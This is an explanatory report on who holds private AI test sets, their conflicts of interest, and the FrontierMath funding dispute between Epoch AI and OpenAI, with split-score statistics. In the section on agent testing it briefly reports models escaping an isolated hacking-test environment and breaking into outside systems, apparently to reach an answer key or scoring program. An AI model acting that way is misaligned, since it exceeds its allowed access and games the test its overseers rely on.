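# Who holds private AI test sets, and their conflicts of interest

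## What a private test set is and what its custodian controls

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring and comparing AI models. Developers, the companies that build the models, quote benchmark scores when they release something new. Buyers, investors and regulators rely on the same scores because few of them can examine a model themselves. Anyone can download the questions and answers of many well-known benchmarks. A private test set keeps its questions and answers hidden from the public so that nobody can train an AI system on them. Its custodian is the organisation that stores the questions, decides who may see them, picks the models to test and decides whether to publish the results. An item is a single question or task, together with its answer or the program that marks it.

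### Why the questions stay secret

A language model learns from a large collection of text, much of it copied from the web. If that text includes a test's items, the model can answer from memory, and its score is no longer good evidence of ability. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: crawlers copy a benchmark's own files; blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions; near-copies get into the example conversations that developers use for later training; and some developers add the items deliberately to rank higher on a leaderboard. Restricting downloads only partly helps, because people repost questions in repositories and forums. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even access-controlled benchmarks can reach training data indirectly.

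*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four public base models, which have had only their first, general round of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt, and even copied a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, from another Chinese company, reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers recomputed the averages over 20 benchmarks and counted every recited item as wrong, ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four to last. That correction may be too harsh, since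 ERNIE might have solved some of those items unaided, though nobody can tell how many.

The standard remedy for contamination is to keep a test's questions, answers or both private. This reduces the risk, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set stops only one, the direct copying of items. For example, if someone builds a private genetics test from published case reports, a model that trained on those reports can recall the answers even though no item has leaked. A model may also have trained on news of the event that a forecasting question asks it to predict, or on so many questions of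 one pattern that a new one poses no real challenge. And a model with web access can sometimes look up the answer during the test.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which simulates a market of developers, buyers and funders. In the simulation, private test sets brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They use the simulation to generate hypotheses, not forecasts.

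The other reason for secrecy is that some items are dangerous in themselves, so a test containing them would need a custodian even if contamination were not a problem. A good question about growing a pathogen may teach the reader something, and a hacking task may include a working attack as its model solution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a set of roughly 1,000 prompts about bacterial weapons, which the firm Nemesys Insights developed with money from the Forum's AI Safety Fund. The Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, delayed release of the prompts pending an information hazard review, which checks whether publication would itself help somebody do harm.

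### The life of an item

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, developed it with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

Whoever designs a test has to turn a worry, such as whether a model could help an amateur grow a virus, into questions that a model can answer. They also decide how many questions each topic gets. If most of the questions involve reading photographs of cells, a developer whose model is good with images will do well, but the published label will still be "virology". In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a similar mismatch, in which a supposed test of general intelligence mostly measures coding or factual recall. Outsiders cannot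 spot such a mismatch if they see neither the questions nor the plan behind them.

Experts then write the items, and other experts try to answer them. The custodian chooses these people and decides which drafts to discard. Custodians want hard items, and one easy way to get them is to try the drafts on a current model and delete those it gets right. If that model belongs to developer A, the finished test puts A at a disadvantage to developer B, because the custodian did not filter the items against B's model, and the final table of scores would not show this.

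The human comparison also comes from this stage. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* cites an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists who answered virology questions in their own specialities with internet access. Any claim that a model "beats the experts" depends on which experts the custodian recruited and how hard those experts tried. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has a private biology test. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the average score of biology PhD holders on that test as 40–50% in the text, but puts the expert baseline at 38% beneath the chart. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a different group of people, but an outsider can't rerun the test to find out.

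A custodian has the most discretion over how the test set is stored. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute limits access to named staff who need to know, and regularly tries to break into its own systems. SecureBio keeps a held-out portion of its tests that no outside body sees, and adds canary strings, unusual strings of characters that make a leaked copy easy to search for. Smaller custodians rely on personal judgement. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) withholds its full benchmark, VirBench, to keep it out of training data, and invites other researchers to write in for access. If a custodian gave one developer an early look, that developer's score would rise, and everyone else would mistake the increase for skill.

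When the model runs on its developer's computers, the custodian has to send the questions there. Truong and colleagues point out that this gives the developer a chance to log each question and train on it later. For this reason, the AI Security Institute wants non-logging guarantees, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a prize organiser, calls one of its unpublished sets only "semi-private". The custodian also chooses the prompt, the tools and the amount of computing the model may use on each question. These choices affect scores even on public tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that its results on the software test SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to such settings. On a private test there may be no other evaluator to compare with. Angulo and colleagues audited published evaluation documents and found that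 only 13% reported how much effort had gone into getting the model's best performance.

When the models being tested are agents, which can use tools and act over many steps, the answers must also be out of their reach while they work. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. The operator's first disclosure and the independent investigation differ on whether the models targeted an answer key or the scoring program.

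The custodian also controls grading. Multiple-choice items are easy to mark. For open questions, the AI Security Institute has experts write a rubric, uses another language model to apply it, and calibrates that grader against human marks. The custodian decides how strict the rubric is and how to score a model's refusal to answer. On two of SecureBio's biology tests, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, yet they scored higher than a newer OpenAI model on the questions they answered. If refusals count as failures, both look far weaker. SecureBio disclosed this, but a custodian that preferred one of the rankings could have published only that one.

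The custodian then decides whether to publish the results. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, said it would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish "a select portion" of its results. SecureBio shows its reports to the developer first. The developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but has no power to cut unfavourable findings. The AI Security Institute writes its methods and a draft report before it starts work on a model. This is a useful safeguard because it makes it harder to drop an awkward result without colleagues noticing, though the public may still not find out.

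A custodian eventually has to retire test items, either because models get nearly all of them right or because the items leak. Replacing expert-written items costs money, so a careless custodian will leave leaked ones in place. SecureBio looks for leaks by comparing scores on its held-out portion with scores on the rest, which is a sensible check, but only SecureBio can perform it. Publishing retired items would let outsiders judge them, but many custodians never do this. For example, NIST, the American standards agency, often keeps the data from its face recognition tests secret even after testing ends, according to Truong and colleagues.

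### Owner, funder, custodian, item writer, tested developer

"The makers" of a test can mean several parties with different powers. The owner holds the legal rights to the items and may be entitled to a copy. The funder pays for the work and can stop paying. The custodian stores the items and runs the test. Item writers know the questions they wrote, however securely the custodian stores them. The tested developer supplies the model and has the most to gain from a good score. One party can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI did when it paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath and also had its own models take it.

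NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July (NIST, 2026), keeps some of the roles well separated. Data providers submit unpublished datasets, model providers submit models, and NIST hosts the test as a neutral third party. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both the data and the models as controlled government information. The first three tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. The roles are less clearly separated in the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio is the custodian and virologists helped write the items, but part of the funding came from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and the Forum's members include companies whose models take the test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, add that developing a test, running it and interpreting it are sometimes hard to separate, partly because interpreting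 the score well can require knowing how the test was developed.

A company that writes questions for developers and is also custodian of a private test set can have a conflict of interest even if nobody cheats. In an invented example, Brightwell Data employs 40 accountants to write tax questions. It sells 5,000 of them, with answers, to developer A as training material, and keeps another 300 in a locked folder to rank tax models on its website. None of the 300 has leaked, but A's model has trained on thousands of questions by the same 40 people, with their phrasing and their idea of a good answer. If A scores 82 and its rival B scores 74, some of the gap may come from that training rather than from knowledge of tax. Brightwell might be able to work out how much, but it has a financial reason not to, because A is a customer. Bansal and Maini's *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes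 a real company in this position, Scale AI, which ranks models from OpenAI and Cohere and has both developers as customers.

### Who the custodians are

Different kinds of custodian are funded differently. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year in public funding, and its parent department, DSIT, plans to give it £60 million a year up to 2029/30. Outside government, funding tends to come from sources closer to the developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many independent assessors as small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies they test. SecureBio asks some firms to cover the cost of testing, does other work without payment, and says it discloses which is which. Developers that test their own models have the clearest conflict of interest, though Thurnherr and colleagues credit them with high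 expertise and low costs.

| Kind of custodian | Example | What it holds | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | AI Security Institute (UK) | Chemistry QA and Biology QA, two private question sets | Government budget |
| Government institute | CAISI (US) | PortBench, a private software test, and others | Government budget |
| Nonprofit evaluator | SecureBio | Virology Capabilities Test and other biology tests | Grants; some developers cover testing costs |
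| Nonprofit evaluator | METR | Software and research tasks, many of them unpublished | Donations |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Epoch AI | FrontierMath | Grants and commissioned work |
| Company with a private leaderboard | Scale AI | The test sets behind its SEAL leaderboards | Sale of training data and related services to developers |
| Company with a private leaderboard | Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Questions and votes from live users, some later released | Investors, and evaluation services for developers |
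| Prize organiser | ARC Prize Foundation | Unpublished ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles | Donations |
| Prize organiser | Kaggle | Hidden sets that decide the final ranking in competitions | Its owner, Google, and competition sponsors |
| The developer itself | OpenAI, Anthropic | Internal tests, with results in the documents that accompany new models | Sale of the models under test |

### Secrecy also shields the custodian

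The main problem with all these arrangements is that secrecy protects the custodian from scrutiny as well as the test from developers. Truong and colleagues observe that outside researchers cannot verify the results on Scale AI's leaderboards, study the errors on particular questions, or check a claim that no model has seen the items before.

In its April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, to rule out mistakes in its own set-up. DeepSeek cannot reproduce CAISI's result on PortBench, which asks models to translate programs from one programming language to another, because CAISI has not released the test. The gap between DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much larger on PortBench (44% against 78%) than on the public SWE-Bench Verified (74% against 81%).

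DeepSeek may have tuned its model to familiar public tests, or something in PortBench's tasks or settings may happen to suit American models. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the tests after seeing who won. DeepSeek's model also trailed by 46% to 79% on the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private puzzles, which CAISI did not write, so a real difference in ability is more likely. But we can't tell from this how much of the 34-point gap on PortBench comes from the model and how much from the items. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of the test, but for now readers have only a one-sentence summary and the scores.

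## Who owns the questions: OpenAI, Epoch AI and FrontierMath

CAISI doesn't sell models, so no company in PortBench's results table owns the test. OpenAI, however, owns FrontierMath and is one of the companies whose models are tested on it. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, collected from professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model answers with a short Python program that returns a number or a formula, and another program marks it right or wrong. This leaves little room for dispute about the marking, but there is disagreement over who can read the problems and how long Epoch took to disclose that.

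### How the sponsorship came out

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. For the full benchmark, Epoch AI approached several potential funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. These details come from Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, after the row had begun.

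More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts their pay at around $300 to $1,000 per problem. To keep the problems secret, Epoch had the mathematicians sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or write them up in shared online editors.

On 7 November 2024 Epoch published the paper that introduced FrontierMath, which named no sponsor. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name the company, but launched without receiving it. Journalists reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them, which was a fair reading of what Epoch had told the public.

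OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. No earlier model had got past 2%. A few hours before OpenAI's livestream that day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper with a new line thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. Epoch didn't disclose in that line that OpenAI owned the problems or had copies of most of the solutions, and it concedes the omission.

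Most people missed the acknowledgement until a post appeared on LessWrong in January 2025. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) identifies its writer as an Epoch contractor. According to the post, Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's money, and most of them believed that only Epoch would ever run the test. Epoch's contract with OpenAI might explain its silence before 20 December, but it can't explain its apparent silence over the following month, when the sponsorship was public. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, noted from the post that Epoch had apparently still not written to the contributors by then.

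Some of the anger was about consent. Several people in the discussion said that contributors worried about AI risk had thought they were helping to build a warning system, and would have refused to do the same work for a company that builds the models. Not everybody felt misled. One contributing mathematician commented under *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* that they had guessed early on that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. They drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and in hindsight were glad they had stayed.

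Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the thread and wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership, most of all with the mathematicians. Epoch later gave a fuller clarification and promised to contact contributors individually.

Outside opinion was split. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". Rute (2025), writing in the Lean theorem prover community's chat forum, thought people were far too hard on Epoch. Epoch had made "a huge mistake", Rute wrote, but until recently most mathematics benchmarks were public, so any developer could train on them, and OpenAI itself had made one of the standard ones. This is a reasonable defence of FrontierMath against the charge of contamination, but a weaker one against the charge of favouritism, because every developer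 can study a public test and only OpenAI could study this one.

### What OpenAI bought

Most of what outsiders know about the contract comes from Epoch's summaries of it.

OpenAI owns the 300 problems, including those whose solutions it has agreed not to see. Epoch describes OpenAI's ownership as typical of commissioned work, and it probably is, because a company that pays for a dataset normally owns it. OpenAI later commissioned a harder set, which became Tier 4 of the benchmark.

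Epoch may test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the result. This is the most valuable term for the public because OpenAI can't suppress a high score by a Google model.

Epoch may not give the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. So a rival can't obtain what OpenAI has, even if it offers to pay and Epoch is willing. (When Epoch tests a rival's model over the internet, the rival's servers receive the problem statements but not the solutions.) University mathematicians who wanted to read the problems behind o3's 25% score, to check whether they were as hard as advertised, would also need consent from the company whose score they were checking. OpenAI might well give it, but it is strange that a tested developer can refuse.

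Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. This requirement has done most of the damage to Epoch's reputation, and OpenAI seems to have gained little from it beyond a few weeks in which FrontierMath looked more independent than it was.

Besiroglu said in January 2025 that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. Readers of the thread told Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the contributors replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Another reader answered that a signed promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. I think both points are right, though the second matters more than it may seem to.

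A company's lawyers can hold its staff to a signed clause, but staff can unknowingly break a spoken promise they never heard about.

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, has since written that OpenAI's sole access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla commits the organisation to a policy that would have ruled out the FrontierMath deal. The policy is to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing the benchmark or by letting any company use it for a fee.

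### Which problems OpenAI can see

Epoch's clarification of January 2025 described a held-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the problem statements but not the solutions. OpenAI would have both for the other 250. The clarification doesn't specify whether "solutions" means only the final answers or also the mathematicians' worked arguments, which would be more useful to a developer because they can help it judge a model's reasoning as well as its result.

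Epoch later published ten of the 300 problems in what it now calls Tiers 1–3 as samples, leaving 290 private. Tier 4, the hardest, has 50 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division of problems between OpenAI and Epoch, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the same figures for Tier 4.

| First version of FrontierMath | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions Epoch holds out |
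|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

The held-out portion of Tier 4 is better protected than that of Tiers 1–3. OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems. In Tiers 1–3 it has every statement, so it could pay specialists to work out the 53 held-out solutions. At several hours of a specialist's time per problem, this would cost OpenAI very little. There's no evidence that it did this, but Epoch's description of the held-out solutions as ones that no AI developer has access to is accurate only if OpenAI hasn't worked them out.

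Epoch released version 2 of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. That leaves 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4. The page repeats that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset of the benchmark", but gives no updated count of the problems OpenAI can and can't access.

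If Epoch deleted the faulty problems and left access unchanged, it now holds out between 48 and 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 and between 13 and 20 problems in Tier 4. If only 13 Tier 4 problems are held out, one more correct answer would raise the score on them by almost eight percentage points.

OpenAI's old copy presumably contains many wrong answers, and Epoch hasn't specified whether it sent OpenAI the corrections. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026 among the work it did with OpenAI, so OpenAI probably received something from that audit.

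### Statements that don't fit together

Epoch's explanations came from several people over several months, and they disagree on points that matter.

Epoch's accounts of whether the contract stopped it from telling the mathematicians appear to conflict. In his apology, Besiroglu said that the contract specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. A few days later, Epoch said in its official clarification that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts could be true if Epoch was free to say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". Besiroglu's remark that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from a lab, without naming the lab, fits that reading.

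Sevilla's account of June 2025 fits the contract explanation less well. It describes the mistake as "only disclosing the OpenAI funding relationship to the contributors who explicitly asked". If Epoch named OpenAI to those who asked, either the contract allowed it or Epoch broke the contract. More likely, the wording is imprecise and Epoch told them only that there was a corporate sponsor. In any of these cases, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, and the contract doesn't excuse its failure to do so.

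The accounts of the held-out portion also conflict. In January 2025, Besiroglu wrote as though it already existed, describing a set "unseen-by-OpenAI" that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. According to the official clarification, Epoch was "finalizing" the set, as Glazer had indicated, and OpenAI would receive the problem statements, so "unseen" was at most true of the solutions. A finished set would have let Epoch check o3's score, but Epoch did not have one ready when OpenAI announced the score.

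It is also unclear who paid for the held-out problems. On the day of the o3 announcement, Besiroglu said on Twitter that they were independently funded, but the clarification says OpenAI owns them "as they commissioned them". OpenAI may have commissioned all 300 problems while someone else paid for the extra work of setting 50 apart. Epoch AI lists a $70,000 grant in March 2025 for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements" from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. This could be that money, but the entry doesn't mention a held-out portion and the date is three months after the tweet.

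Epoch AI is a small organisation, and the people who negotiated the contract, recruited the mathematicians and answered questions online seem to have had different ideas of what the deal was. This does not look like a planned deception, but it had much the same effect on anyone relying on the benchmark.

### How access helps without training

The verbal promise covered training, but a developer that fully keeps such a promise can still benefit considerably from having the test.

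The simplest use is to choose among the many versions of a model that a developer produces. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each with a 20% chance of solving any given problem, and runs them all on 180 problems. On average a version will solve 36. Scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 problems, so the highest of the ten can be expected to be about 44. The developer picks that version and reports nearly 25%, although it is no better than the other nine. In practice versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems, which makes the effect smaller. A rival that gets only one attempt, run by the custodian, can't choose its best score this way.

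Selection can also produce real improvements, which worried many people on LessWrong. A commenter under *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* described machine-learning research as trying a lot of things and seeing what works. This requires a test hard enough to show a difference between two methods, and by late 2024 good models were getting nearly everything right on the older mathematics tests. If Epoch ran FrontierMath only on finished models, OpenAI would get one score every few months. With its own copy, OpenAI can run the test every night on small experimental models and keep whichever change raises the score.

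The post suggests a more technical use. Some reasoning systems may rely on a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of an argument so that the first can drop bad approaches and pursue good ones. It's difficult to know whether such a grader works on very hard mathematics, because few hard problems have reliable solutions to test it on. FrontierMath would supply a few hundred. The developer could compare the model's grades with the correct solutions, adjust the grader, and improve the reasoning system without training that system on any FrontierMath problems. The post explicitly does not claim that OpenAI did this.

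Access also lets a developer tune the test setup. In Epoch AI's own runs, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model can run Python code, but each piece of code must finish within 30 seconds, and the model must submit an answer before it runs out of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A developer with the problems can find out how often its model loses marks because its code runs too slowly or it fails to submit an answer, and rewrite the instructions until that stops happening. Some of this tuning is legitimate, since the test should measure mathematics rather than how well a model follows submission rules. But a rival without the problems has to guess where its model makes the same mistakes.

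The problem statements alone show the mix of topics. Someone at OpenAI could count how many problems come from number theory and how many from algebraic geometry, then order new training problems in the same proportions. The new problems would share no text with FrontierMath, so a search of the training data for copied items would find nothing. In the interview with Fortune, Marcus raised the related possibility of data augmentation, which here would mean generating variations on the problems and training on those. It is unclear whether the verbal promise forbids that, because nobody wrote down its wording.

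One sceptic in the same LessWrong discussion asked why OpenAI couldn't set aside some of its own problems for testing, or hire mathematicians to write new ones, which would have taken little time and, for OpenAI, little money. This seems a strong objection to the claim that Epoch sped up AI progress, since OpenAI had the money and mathematicians were evidently willing to write problems for a few hundred dollars each. The reply was that problems set aside from training data make a poorer test. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the difference was large.

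But the objection doesn't show that the scores are fair. Problems that OpenAI commissioned for itself would make its models better at mathematics in general. Only FrontierMath itself can show what is on the test, which style of answer the grading program accepts, or which of ten model versions happens to do best on its questions, and OpenAI was the only competitor that had it.

The sceptic also had a good argument for giving developers some access. Getting the best performance out of a model can take far more computing than a nonprofit can afford, so if Epoch had run every evaluation itself, its published scores might have understated what the models could do. That argument supports letting every developer run the test, or running it for them at the developer's expense, but not an exclusive arrangement.

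### The 25% and the 10%

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, went further than the verbal promise, writing on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Taken literally, that rules out using the data to choose between versions or check a reward model, as well as for training. But it is one employee's statement about two models, and it doesn't cover what OpenAI did with the problems afterwards. When Meyer's article appeared on 21 January 2025, OpenAI had not yet answered Fortune's question about whether it had used its access in training o3.

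The dates give the denial some support. OpenAI ran its test on a set of 180 problems whose file name includes the date 26 November 2024, and it announced the result 24 days later. That is a short time to retrain a large model to do well on a new test, though long enough to adjust prompts and settings. OpenAI may have received some of the problems earlier.

Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, gave a personal opinion on Reddit that the score was "legit", that OpenAI hadn't trained on the dataset, and that it had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But Glazer said Epoch couldn't vouch for the figure until it had run its own evaluation on problems the model hadn't seen. Glazer knew the problems better than almost anyone, so the opinion deserves some weight. The claim about incentives is the weakest part, because the jump from 2% to 25% was one of the most striking results in the o3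 launch and OpenAI used the chart in its marketing. A better reason to believe OpenAI is that cheating would have been risky, since many employees would have known, and rather pointless, since a company that trains on its best mathematics test can no longer use it to measure progress.

Even if o3's 25% score was honest, it was hard to interpret. According to the LessWrong post on lessons from the affair, roughly a quarter of the problems are at the level of olympiads, the competitions for gifted school students, half are of middle difficulty, and a quarter would take an expert weeks. OpenAI had the problems and could have published o3's results by difficulty, but it didn't, so in principle o3 could have scored 25% by solving only the easiest quarter. A commenter pointed to posts by Glazer suggesting that o3 had solved some harder problems too.

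In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public. Epoch ran it on the 290 private problems and got about 10%.

There are fairly good innocent explanations for this, though many people took it as proof that the December figure was inflated. The o3 that OpenAI released was not the same model as the one it had shown in December. Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's runs, offers three more explanations: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts), it may have let the model compute for longer, and it used 180 problems where Epoch used 290.

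The change of problems can't explain the whole gap in scores. The released o3's score of 10% on 290 problems means it solved 29. Even if the earlier 180 problems were all among the 290, and all 29 successes fell within them, it would have scored only 16% on OpenAI's set. Most of the remaining gap must come from the model, the scaffold or the computing.

A difference in computing is a plausible explanation. In November 2025 Epoch raised its token limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models kept reaching the old limit. That implies a limit of around 100,000 tokens when Epoch tested o3 in April. A system that tries a problem many times and takes the most common answer would have used that up quickly.

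A similar gap had already appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Two gaps of this size, in the same direction, suggest that OpenAI's way of running the test regularly produces much higher scores than Epoch's. The reason could be money and engineering, or it could be having the problems to practise on. It's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

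Epoch has since compared later OpenAI models' results on the shared and held-out problems and found no statistically significant difference. It could not make that comparison for the o3 record that started the dispute, because the held-out problems weren't ready in December 2024, and by the time they were, OpenAI had released a different version of o3.

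## What outsiders can learn about a test they cannot read

FrontierMath scores are public, though almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI can read the problems. A custodian with a held-out set can make the scores more informative by reporting them separately for the held-out problems and the rest. If OpenAI trained on the problems it holds, or used them to choose between versions of a model, its models should do better on those problems than on the ones Epoch kept back. If having the problems didn't help OpenAI, its models should do about equally well on both groups, as long as the groups are equally hard.

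### The split scores

Epoch AI has published such a split for three OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 Pro, it gives results on both Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers only Tier 4, the hardest, for GPT-5.2 Pro. An earlier post also covers only Tier 4, for GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch AI ran twice. In the table, "shared" problems are those whose solutions OpenAI has.

| Model and tier | Shared problems solved | Held-out problems solved | Gap (shared minus held-out) | 95% confidence interval | Fisher's exact test |
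|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points | −4 to +24 | p = 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | −53 to −2 | p = 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | −55 to −5 | p = 0.03 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | −37 to +7 | p = 0.25 |

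(Epoch gives percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro, so its counts here are the nearest whole numbers. The intervals use Newcombe's method, which copes better with small samples than the textbook formula.)

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 145 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. If each result were written on a card and the cards were shuffled, a hand of 53 would contain 26 or 27 correct answers on average. A hand at least as lopsided as the real one, with 22 or fewer correct answers or 31 or more, would come up 22% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, so the ten-point gap could easily be luck.

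The gap could also easily be real. The confidence interval is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, and here it runs from a 4-point disadvantage for OpenAI to a 24-point advantage. An advantage of 20 points would fit the Tiers 1–3 figures about as well as no advantage. Epoch is right that the gap isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that OpenAI gained nothing.

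### How big an advantage could hide

The Tiers 1–3 check can reliably detect only an advantage of roughly 20 percentage points or more. With 237 problems in one group, 53 in the other and scores near 50%, the gap between the groups' scores has a standard error of about 7.6 points. By custom, a reliable check finds a real advantage four times out of five, which requires an advantage of about 2.8 standard errors, or 21 points. The check would miss a real advantage of 10 points about three times out of four.

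Ten points is a large difference on this benchmark. Epoch AI called it a substantial jump when GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record by 12 points, from 19% to 31%. But Tier 4 has so few problems that comparing scores on the two sets (28 problems against 20) would reliably reveal only an advantage of around 40 points.

Holding out more problems would help only somewhat. If Epoch had divided the 290 private problems equally, 145 to each side, the check could reliably detect an advantage of 16 points or more. Detecting a 10-point advantage with 237 shared problems would take about 1,100 held-out ones, more than three times the whole benchmark and more than anyone is likely to write.

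The same limit applies to tests for dangerous capabilities. Even if SecureBio held out half of the 322 questions in its Virology Capabilities Test to check for leaks, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more. A leak that made a model look somewhat better at virology than it is would probably go unnoticed. It would probably also go unnoticed if a developer quietly used the questions to check that its safeguards worked on those topics.

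Scores from single runs are also erratic when a test has few problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems on the web app and six on Epoch's own software, but only four were the same. In a group of 20 problems, getting two more right or wrong changes the score by ten points.

### Why the models did better on problems OpenAI didn't have

All three models solved a larger share of the held-out Tier 4 problems than of the shared ones. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for GPT-5.2 Pro. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the confidence interval just excludes zero, but Fisher's test, which is more cautious with small samples, gives a p-value of 0.07.

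Having a copy of a problem and its solution shouldn't make a model worse at it. Apart from luck, the more likely explanation is that the 28 shared problems are harder than the 20 held-out ones. All three results fit this explanation, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because the models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, solved 11 of the 13 problems that any earlier model had solved.

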